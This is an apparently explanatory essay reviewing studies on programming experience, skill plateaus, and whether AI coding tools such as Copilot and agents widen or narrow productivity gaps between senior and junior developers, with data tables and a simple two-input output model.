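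Many programmers don't look for feedback systematically. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, Baltes and Diehl asked developers whether they regularly monitored their own work, and only 39% of the 204 who answered said yes. Peer review was the most common method among those who did. One developer tracked how often he won technical arguments with colleagues, which could be informative among equals but would be unreliable for someone whose colleagues are afraid to disagree.

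Boykis's essay *The local minima of suckiness*, inspired by Dietrich's, retells a happier story from a 1971 book by Gerald Weinberg. A programmer called Bill asked a colleague, Marilyn, to check 13 lines of code, and she found 17 bugs. Bill thought this was so funny that he told everyone, and others found several more. He got quick, clear feedback from someone who had not written the code. It also helped that he saw the mistakes as facts to learn from instead of attacks on himself.

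### What happens to performance as the years add up

If routine work soon stops improving people, programmers with many years in industry should do little better on a test than those with a few. Dieste, Aranda and colleagues tested 126 programmers for *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* (2017), in six sessions at companies and four at universities. After four hours of training, each person had two hours to write a small program that either steered a vehicle around a grid or kept score at bowling. The researchers then ran their own checks on the code. They measured productivity as the share of all checks the code passed, and quality as how correct the attempted parts were.

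| Overall programming experience | Students' productivity | Professionals' productivity | Professionals' quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 26% | 47% | 59% |
| 2–5 years | 46% | 36% | 61% |
| 5–10 years | 53% | 36% | 63% |
| Over 10 years | (one person) | 24% | 54% |

Students with more experience did better, but professionals with more experience did no better and perhaps worse. The apparent decline is uncertain because only five professionals had under two years' experience and 15 had over ten. Dieste and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. Each extra year of programming at university was associated with quality and productivity scores about four percentage points higher, while extra years in industry made no detectable difference to either.

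A separate analysis found one early benefit from industrial work. Among people given an ordinary specification rather than one broken into small steps, those with less than about 0.6 years in industry averaged 19% for quality, while the rest averaged 56%. This looks like fast early improvement followed by a plateau, but the less experienced group had only 17 people, and the researchers found the cut-off by searching the data.

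Dieste and colleagues suggest that university courses resemble deliberate practice, with harder exercises each term and marks for every one, while work in industry is mostly routine. This is plausible, but they did not measure how anyone practised. University exercises also resemble the test, which was short, self-contained and outside the professionals' usual field. The study compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. If the best programmers tend to move into management, their absence could make experience look useless even if everyone improves. Henley, discussing another study in which years of experience mattered little, suggests that programmers may stop practising once they are comfortable, or that puzzle-like tests may not measure how well people do their jobs.

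Studying code that people wrote for themselves avoids some of these problems. Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo ran an automatic checker over 401 projects by 98 freelancers in *Aged to Perfection* (2025). Freelancers with more than five years in a language had the fewest problems per thousand lines, and those with three to five years had the most, even more than beginners, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The checker detects unreliable or hard-to-maintain code, not whether the program does what a client needed. Earlier findings also conflict. Lopes and colleagues cite a study of 38 Apache systems in which experienced developers left less technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder.

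Records of real work suggest that experience helps if it is the right kind. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises several such studies. Boh and colleagues found in 2007 that an individual's productivity rose most with specialised experience in the system they were working on. Narayanan and colleagues found in 2009 that a variety of tasks helps, but only up to a point. Singh and colleagues studied six years of data from open-source projects and found in 2011 that developers learned most from their peers. In a 50-month record of software-design contests, participants improved more when they competed against a superstar.

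Boh's result need not contradict the test results. Dieste and colleagues chose tasks unrelated to anybody's job so that knowledge of a particular field could not help, while Boh and colleagues looked at people working on systems they knew. After ten years at the shop, a programmer might know everything about the warehouse's address labels but have learned very little that would help with a test task about a vehicle on a grid. The findings on variety and peers also fit the account of plateaus. New tasks interrupt habits, and seeing a colleague get better results can show programmers that their own method limits how much they can improve. Too much variety, though, may leave no time to learn any one system properly.

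Developers don't equate expertise with years of experience. The 335 in Baltes and Diehl's surveys described experts as people who write clear, maintainable code, solve problems and keep learning. Asked for the most important tasks an expert should be good at, they mentioned designing the structure of software 95 times, writing code 91 times and understanding requirements 52 times. About 42% of those asked had seen their own or a colleague's programming get worse over time. They blamed lost motivation more often than age, and the most common reason for losing motivation was work that had become routine. One developer noticed people procrastinating after six months or more on the same tasks. These are opinions from the roughly one in ten who replied to the invitation, but they suggest that some stalled programmers know they are bored and so wouldn't count as expert beginners.

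### How much deliberate practice explains

The best-known challenge to Ericsson is a 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but less than 1% in professions. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) concluded that practice matters in complex fields but consistently explains less than half of the variation in performance.

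That is a serious problem for Ericsson's strongest claims. In a 1993 paper quoted by Hambrick et al. (2020), he and two co-authors wrote that their account of exceptional performance "does not depend on scarcity of innate ability (talent)". Few would now go that far. Kahneman and Klein, who share Ericsson's interest in practice and feedback, wrote that "talent surely matters".

Ericsson replied that the meta-analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice as he defined it, because no teacher had designed them around the learner's weaknesses. Harwell and Southwick, defending his approach in 2021, similarly reject the popular idea that 10,000 hours of any kind of practice will make someone an expert. Ericsson's objection is reasonable, since a day's training course at work has little in common with weekly violin lessons. But a stricter definition means that fewer programmers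 have ever done any deliberate practice, which leaves less evidence about what it would do for them. Ericsson admitted that activities meeting all the criteria were hard to find outside music, though he cited one study of insurance agents in which those who engaged in deliberate practice received better performance ratings.

The figure for professions measures how far differences in practice account for differences between people, not how much practice would help them. If nobody at a firm did any deliberate practice, practice would explain none of the differences between its programmers, even if an hour a week would improve every one of them. A figure close to zero could mean that practice is useless in professions, that hardly anyone does it, or that researchers measured it badly.

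Ericsson's explanation of plateaus can hold even if he is wrong about talent. It requires only that routine work stops producing improvement after a while, which Macnamara's result doesn't contradict. Galton's explanation, that people reach a natural limit, is harder to dismiss, because a test like Dieste's can't distinguish a programmer who has reached their limit from one who has stopped learning. But Rob Myers, the Unix programmer who commented on Dietrich's essay, improved after 13 years once he began programming in pairs, so at least one long plateau was not a natural limit.

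### What years of experience can stand for

Years of experience predict a programmer's skill best at the start of a career. Someone with two years' experience can probably turn an ordinary specification into working code, while someone with two months' may not be able to. After that, years of experience are a better guide to what a person has had the chance to learn than to what they have learned. Ericsson cites research across occupations in which length of experience was only weakly related to job performance beyond the first two years. In Baltes and Diehl's survey of older developers, who had a median of 35 years' programming experience, years of experience no longer correlated even with self-rated expertise.

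Years spent on one system are a poor guide to how well a programmer would do elsewhere, or to whether they are still improving. They are a better guide to how well the programmer knows that system, and that knowledge can be very valuable to the firm that owns it.

Programmers with the same years of experience can have had very different chances to learn. Suppose two programmers each have ten years. One changed jobs every eighteen months and always left before their designs were old enough to cause trouble. The other stayed long enough to repair two of their own designs and had colleagues who explained the flaws. An interviewer could learn more by asking each of them about a design they came to regret, and what they did differently the next time, than by reading the number of years on their CVs.

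## The argument that AI tools reward deep expertise

People who expect AI tools to favour deep expertise usually begin by distinguishing code that works from code that suits its purpose. In *Rift Between Junior and Senior Developers*, the developer Gee (2024) points out that juniors learn from exercises with a correct answer, so they tend to think a job is finished once the code solves the problem. Experienced developers know that most problems have several good solutions, and have some idea what the choice depends on. They may notice that AI-generated code runs but ignores the team's libraries, is too slow or overlooks something specific to the business. A junior may force that code into the program anyway. Gee doesn't blame juniors for this, having once done much the same with answers found through the early search engine AltaVista.

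Gee wrote in October 2024, before coding agents were common, but the point applies to them too. At the online shop, a junior and a senior programmer could give an agent the same one-line request for an address form and get the same code back. The senior would then ask what happens to the labels the warehouse has already printed.

### Four premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. AI makes routine code cheap.
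2. Useful software still needs people to specify it, design it, review it and work out why it fails.
3. Code and this other work are complements.
4. Experienced programmers do the other work better.

If all four are true, cheap code raises the output of experienced programmers more than that of juniors, and the output gap grows.

Hardly anyone disputes that routine code has become easier to produce. The argument also depends on a claim that is easier to overlook, that design and review are complements of code. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input becomes cheaper or more plentiful, as petrol did when more people could afford cars. Software could need design and review even if they weren't complements of code. For example, a team might make up for poor design by having an agent build ten versions of a feature and keeping the one customers liked best. The extra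 code would then replace some of the team's judgement instead of making it more valuable.

Whether experienced programmers do the other work better depends on what "experienced" means. In the tests by Dieste and colleagues, extra years in industry made no detectable difference, while in Boh's records people became more productive on the system they worked on. The premise is therefore better supported for people with good judgement, or with knowledge of a particular system, than for people with many years of work or a senior title. An expert beginner with fifteen years' experience would gain no more from code that is quick to produce than a junior with equally poor judgement.

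### Expert know-how for novices

Critics of this argument agree that expertise is valuable but expect AI tools to spread it. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can use it but would struggle to write it down as rules. Earlier software could automate only work that somebody could spell out. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, stress that AI systems can acquire tacit knowledge, as people do. A language model trained on the work of many good programmers can remind a junior programmer to handle blank addresses or two people changing the same order at once. A senior programmer would already know to do this, so the junior gains more from the tool.

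Ide and Talamàs build on a standard economic model of how firms use knowledge. Less knowledgeable people try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. At the shop, the juniors would take the tickets and the senior would help when they got stuck.

Who gains from AI in a firm like this should depend on which job the AI does. An agent that takes the tickets competes with the juniors. It also produces far more work than a few juniors could, leaving the senior more exceptions to handle and making the senior's help more valuable. An agent that answers the juniors' questions lets them finish tickets they would once have passed to the senior, so the senior's help becomes less scarce.

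Coding agents do both jobs, often in the same afternoon. They also can't always be ranked above or below a person on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the model to several kinds of knowledge, so that a person and an AI system can each solve problems the other can't, and together can solve some that neither could alone. An agent might be better at payment software than anyone at the shop but have no information about the warehouse's four o'clock labels. Seniors would then keep their advantage in whatever they have learned about the firm and never written down, but lose it in anything an AI system can learn from public code.

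### Which part of the job disappears

Even if AI tools widen the output gap between experienced and junior programmers, pay and hiring also depend on how many people can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when automation removes the easier tasks from a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it removes the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

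They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk in the United States. Computers took over routine work from both, leaving accounting clerks with problems that needed specialist knowledge and inventory clerks mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers, employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
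| Stock and inventory clerks, employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their typical hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Where automation had removed inexpert tasks, wages rose and employment fell relative to the average, and where it had removed expert tasks, the reverse happened. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk got more done and firms needed only so much bookkeeping.

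If writing code was the easy part of the job, programmers are like accounting clerks, and those who can do the rest should earn more. But writing code may have been the skill that kept other people out of the work. An accountant who knows the reconciliation rules can now get a working script without learning Python, and to that extent programmers are like inventory clerks.

The answer may also differ by job level, since a task can be expert work in one job and supporting work in another. Writing code is probably the most demanding part of many juniors' work, while a senior may spend most of the day on design and review. A coding agent could then make junior jobs easier to enter and worse paid, and senior jobs harder to qualify for.

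This is an extrapolation, because Autor and Thompson compared whole occupations, not experience levels within one. They also assume that each worker must do every task left after automation, but a software team can assign design to one person and testing to another.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

If useful software needs judgement as well as code, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because some who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

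Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, the increases became smaller at each stage on the way to a release:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
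| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues model software development as a series of stages, each combining the output of the previous one with further work by people or AI. If an agent doubles the amount of code but nobody has more time to check it and fit it together, only part of the gain reaches the next stage, and even less reaches the one after.

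How much a gain at one stage raises final output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort at the next. At that level, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

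This is indirect evidence that code and other work are complements. The team observed gains shrinking from stage to stage and chose the elasticity that best fitted them, without measuring anyone's judgement. The gains could also shrink because developers put more into each release than they used to, or because an agent writes fifty lines where a person would have written ten. Developers also choose when to take up a tool, and some may do so because they have a big project ahead, although the team found no sign that adopters' activity was already rising faster than the comparison group's.

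Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that most had more of them since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise, and a growing share of the apps attracted hardly anyone. The additional apps may be poor, in which case better judgement would help. But people may just not have found them yet, and a more expert programmer would make little difference to that.

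These results are evidence that something besides code limits output, but they don't show that experienced programmers have more of it, because none of them compares experts with novices.

### Reviewers under pressure

Records from inside firms show more clearly where the additional code gets held up. Chen and Stratton used data on about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. There was no detectable increase in the number of tasks and features the firms completed, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. The average task did not seem to get bigger either, based on a statistical prediction of how long each one would take an engineer.

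Chen and Stratton's explanation is code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more revisions. We would expect this if AI tools reward expertise, because somebody has to understand a change well enough to find fault with it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that got around this limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, the average active one was submitting 44 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21. AI accounts for a 1.5- to 2.1-fold increase, depending on how much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 it caused.

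The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handed much of the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

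If careful human review were essential, this should have done some damage, but developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no burst of bug fixes in the two weeks after developers merged AI-written code. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, the AI reviewers may have caught enough of the mistakes, or the damage may take longer to appear. Two weeks is far too short to observe the slow feedback on design that Dietrich described.

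Adopting AI also raised developers' pull requests more in newer code, by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Old programs tend to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, so an agent working on them may need more help from people who remember those decisions. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of the code's age.

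Ordinary, senior and staff engineers had similar gains in pull requests, which seems to count against the argument. But pull requests reflect how much code engineers produce more than how good their judgement is, and job titles are also a poor measure of judgement.

### A model with two inputs

The effect of complements on the output gap is easier to see in a model with only two inputs. Let *c* be the amount of code a programmer can get, *j* the programmer's judgement and *Y* their useful output:

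Y = (0.5c^(−3) + 0.5j^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, the estimate from GitHub. The equal weights of 0.5 and the judgement scores of 1 for the junior and 1.5 for the senior are illustrative. Without AI, each can produce one unit of code, so the junior's output is 1 and the senior's is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.296)^(−1/3), or about 1.16.

| Code available to each | Junior's output | Senior's output | Ratio | Difference |
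|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.68 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 1.26 | 1.89 | 1.50 | 0.63 |

As code becomes unlimited, c^(−3) falls to zero and the formula reduces to Y = 1.26j. Output then depends on judgement alone, so the senior produces 1.5 times as much as the junior. The gap widens both as a ratio and as a difference. Most of the widening comes with the first doubling of code, because the junior can hardly use any more after that.

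This result depends on the inputs being complements. With an elasticity of 2, which would make them substitutes, the formula becomes Y = (0.5√c + 0.5√j)². The ratio of the senior's output to the junior's then falls from 1.24 to 1.11 as code increases from 1 to 10.

The model can also include the rival argument, that AI improves juniors' judgement. If AI raises the junior's judgement to 1.5 and leaves the senior's unchanged, the gap vanishes. If it raises the junior's judgement only halfway, to 1.25, the senior produces 1.2 times as much with unlimited code, up from 1.16 times before AI. The ratio falls below its pre-AI level only if the tool raises the junior's judgement above about 1.3, closing roughly 60% of the gap in judgement. Both arguments can therefore be partly right, because a tool can teach juniors a good deal and still leave them further behind seniors.

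An expert beginner who has written the same kind of code for fifteen years, and writes it very fast, might have a code score of 1.5 and a judgement score of 1. A real expert might have a code score of 1 and a judgement score of 1.5. Without AI, both produce 1.16. With unlimited code, the expert beginner produces 1.26 and the expert 1.89, because speed at routine coding no longer makes up for poor judgement. An employer would have to measure useful output to notice the difference, since the two might still make the same number of commits.

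The model leaves out what people do with the time they save. A junior who no longer has to write the address form could spend the afternoon at the warehouse learning how it prints labels, and come back with better judgement.

### If agents take over judgement

Senior programmers keep their advantage in the model only as long as people supply the judgement, and each generation of tools has taken over more of the work. Demirer and colleagues describe autocomplete as affecting only the writing of lines, while autonomous agents can produce whole pull requests. No tool yet reaches the project or release stages. If a future tool did, its gains would pass through fewer human stages and have a larger effect on finished software. The model would have no limit on output if no human stages remained.

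METR's time horizons suggest how fast AI agents could take over expert work. According to Newsroom America, they doubled every four months on the original chart, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. To complete a long programming task, an agent has to choose a design, notice when it isn't working and find out why its tests fail. That is much of the work that, according to the argument for expertise, still needs people.

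The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human times were off by as much as people's times typically differ.

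Agents can also be expected to do best on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America explains that much of AI models' progress in coding has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. Kahneman and Klein similarly found that human intuition needs quick, clear feedback to become reliable. The design decisions that programmers are slow to learn from may therefore be hard for models to learn from too. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and at designing new evaluations.

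Progress on everyday work also looks slower than the benchmarks suggest. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete in the company's internal work grew far more slowly than expected from METR's trend.

Defenders can reply that however capable agents become, someone must still decide what the software should do and take responsibility for the result. An agent can list the ways to charge for a new address abroad, but the shop has to choose one. If a thief uses the form to redirect parcels, customers will complain to the shop. The agent users surveyed by Ververs and colleagues seem to agree, since more than 80% left both setting the aim of a task and making the final judgement mainly to people.

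The reply makes a convincing case that people are needed, but a weaker case that they must be expert programmers. Deciding what is wanted takes knowledge of the business, which a customer-service manager may have and a senior programmer may lack. Taking responsibility for the result requires technical expertise only if the person checks the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment.

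An expert's approval is worth more than a manager's as long as the expert finds faults that the agents have missed. If the agents come to find nearly all of them, including the label the warehouse printed before the customer moved, the shop would still need somebody to decide who pays for the second delivery, but that person would not have to be a programmer.

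## Evidence that AI tools narrow the gap in output

The expectation that AI would help beginners most comes from customer support, not programming. In late 2020, a large company that sells business software to small American firms began giving its support staff an AI assistant. Most of them worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. The staff could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

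In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents. The company had few training places and licences, so people on the same team got the AI assistant at different times, and the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more. The most skilled and experienced gained very little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Workers who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers who had more than six months' experience but no assistant.

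The likely reason is how the assistant's makers trained it. They used past conversations and marked the ones handled by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Newcomers could learn such habits from the assistant, but people who already had them had little to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. Workers also kept some of their gains when outages left them without suggestions, which suggests they had learned something. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

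Critics of the argument for expertise expect something similar in programming. But senior programmers often do different work from juniors, whereas the support staff all did the same work because the company gave each chat to whoever was free. The support assistant also learned from the company's best workers, while GitHub Copilot learned from public code.

### One web server, 95 freelancers

The best-known early experiment with programmers took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers to write a simple JavaScript web server that had to pass 12 tests. They gave Copilot, then an autocomplete assistant, to 45 freelancers chosen at random. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

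Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The Copilot group therefore worked at more than twice the speed, so the usual summary, "55.8% faster", understates the result.

The evidence about beginners was much weaker. Peng and colleagues estimated that each extra year of professional coding reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, but the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Only 70 people finished the task, and few were beginners. The advertisement had asked for experienced JavaScript engineers, and the average participant had been coding for six years. People who spent more hours a day coding also benefited more, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that Copilot most helps those with the least practice.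 Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

### Field experiments at three companies

Better evidence comes from programmers doing their normal jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, since published in *Management Science*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Microsoft and Accenture gave access to a random group of developers and made the others wait. The manufacturer gave everyone access within a few weeks but randomised the dates. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. The intervals in the table extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

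| Company | Developers analysed | Start of experiment | Effect on pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | September 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight in the combined figure and the manufacturer 6%, because Cui and colleagues weighted each company by the precision of its estimate. The manufacturer had most of the developers, but its estimate is imprecise because its staggered start left only a few weeks in which some teams had Copilot and others didn't. The intervals are wide because developers' output varies so much from week to week. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks in the data.

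Accenture had also started an earlier experiment but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect among those who remained was a 39% fall in pull requests, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could easily have been a rise. Including this experiment would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

More pull requests are an improvement only if the code is as good as before. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests after developers started using Copilot. At Accenture, however, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. A build turns the code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code contains certain errors. The researchers concluded that the effect on quality may differ between companies, but they could measure quality only roughly.

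### Who gained at Microsoft

Only Microsoft supplied data on developers' tenure and job level. Cui and colleagues grouped its developers by tenure, job level, and productivity before the experiment, then estimated the effects on these groups in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The simpler estimate, called the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who was offered Copilot, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone who wasn't. Only 8.5% of the developers in Microsoft's treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails the following February.

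The 26% in the table instead estimates the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of the offer. Researchers in effect calculate this by dividing the offer's effect on output by its effect on uptake. Suppose an offer raises a group's output by 4% and gets an extra 20% of the group to use the tool. If the offer doesn't affect the output of people who ignore it, the extra users' output must have risen by 4% ÷ 0.2 = 20%. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% and the estimated effect on users was 22%, which implies that the offer increased uptake by about 18 percentage points on average. Neither the 3.9% nor the 22% was statistically significant on its own.

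| Microsoft developers | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Effect of being offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at company | +39% | +15% |
| Longer time at company | +13% | −5% |
| Junior level | +40% | +13% |
| Senior level | +7% | −8% |
| Less productive before | +33% | +11% |
| More productive before | +24% | −3% |

In both columns, Copilot appears to have narrowed the gap when it is measured as a ratio. The differences between groups are statistically significant only in the right-hand column, where a larger gain from being offered Copilot could mean that juniors benefit more from using it or that more of them use it. By the end of the data, 82% of newer staff had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff, as had 79% of juniors and 74% of seniors.

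The left-hand column adjusts for uptake, and the differences between groups in that column could be due to chance. If Copilot had helped juniors and seniors equally, a gap at least as large as the one between 40% and 7% would appear about 13% of the time. The equivalent probability is 21% when developers are compared by time at the company and 65% when they are compared by earlier productivity. The adjustment is also incomplete, because it counts anyone who has tried Copilot once as a user. Longer-serving developers were more likely to stop using it after trying it, which may have lowered their estimate, but juniors and seniors were about equally likely to keep using it.

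Uptake alone can't explain the right-hand column either. If Copilot helped everyone who used it equally, a group with low uptake would gain less from the offer, but its output wouldn't fall. And if uptake among newer staff was near the average of 18 points, a 15% gain from the offer would mean that users' output rose by more than 80%, about twice the estimate in the left-hand column. Something else probably widened the difference. Microsoft randomised about two-thirds of the developers by team, so seniors on teams with Copilot may have had more of their juniors' code to review and less time to write their own. The study didn't test this.

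MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reported gains of 27% to 39% for newer and junior developers and 8% to 13% for senior ones. Each range spans the lowest and highest estimates across pull requests, commits and builds, and is not a margin of error. The estimates come from the comparison by time at the company. Demirer told the school that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". That fairly summarizes the estimates, but the data are too noisy to rule out a substantial gain for this group.

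Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of experience. The study split engineers at the median tenure, somewhere between two and four years, so an engineer who had joined a year earlier after two decades elsewhere would count as a newcomer. Newcomers may therefore have gained more partly because they didn't know Microsoft's code, whatever their general skill. That would fit the finding that the support staff gained most from AI on relatively rare problems, which they had had the least chance to learn.

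Copilot may have widened the absolute gap in pull requests even if it narrowed the relative gap. The more productive developers gained 24% and the others gained 33%, so the absolute gap grew if the more productive group started with more than about 1.4 times as many pull requests. Cui and colleagues report only percentages for each group, but the starting ratio was probably higher than that because they split the developers at the median number of pull requests.

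Even so, newer, more junior and less productive developers had larger estimated gains in pull requests, commits and builds. In their later study of GitHub, Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found larger gains in commits among less active developers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concluded from experiments in several occupations that AI tends to help less skilled workers more and may reduce inequality at work. Its evidence on programmers mostly concerns autocomplete, which left design, review and most debugging to the programmer.

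### Experienced developers on code they knew

If beginners gain most from AI because experts have little left to gain, AI should be least helpful to experts working on code they know very well. METR ran a trial with such experts in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers recruited had contributed to open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

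The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared the times developers recorded, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not appear more productive by splitting one change into several pull requests.

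Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted a cut of about 39%. Using AI was optional on every task, so the developers who lost time with it presumably used it because they thought it helped. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment instead underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect.

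Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to these developers and projects. They warned against concluding that AI slows down most programmers. The result is still useful here because the developers had long experience and knew the code well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years may already know which file to change, while an AI tool has to find it and may miss a convention that nobody wrote down. At the online shop, the programmer who set up the four o'clock labels might need longer to explain them to the tool than to make the change by hand.

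The developers in the trial were experienced and knew their projects well, so its results don't show whether experience or familiarity caused the slowdown. The same developers might have saved time on a project they had never seen.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents had improved and many more developers were using them. The trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the early results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

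| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers apparently went from losing time with AI to saving it, although both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026, but that the trial gave an unreliable estimate of how much.

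The main problem was that some developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150, which may have made developers more willing. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another didn't complete any of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

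A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so the total falls from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, and the measured saving would be only 7%.

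The blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task times by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest benefits, which raised the overall figure to 20%. TFD meant this as a rough exercise, not a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks, and deliberately chose assumptions that produced large savings.

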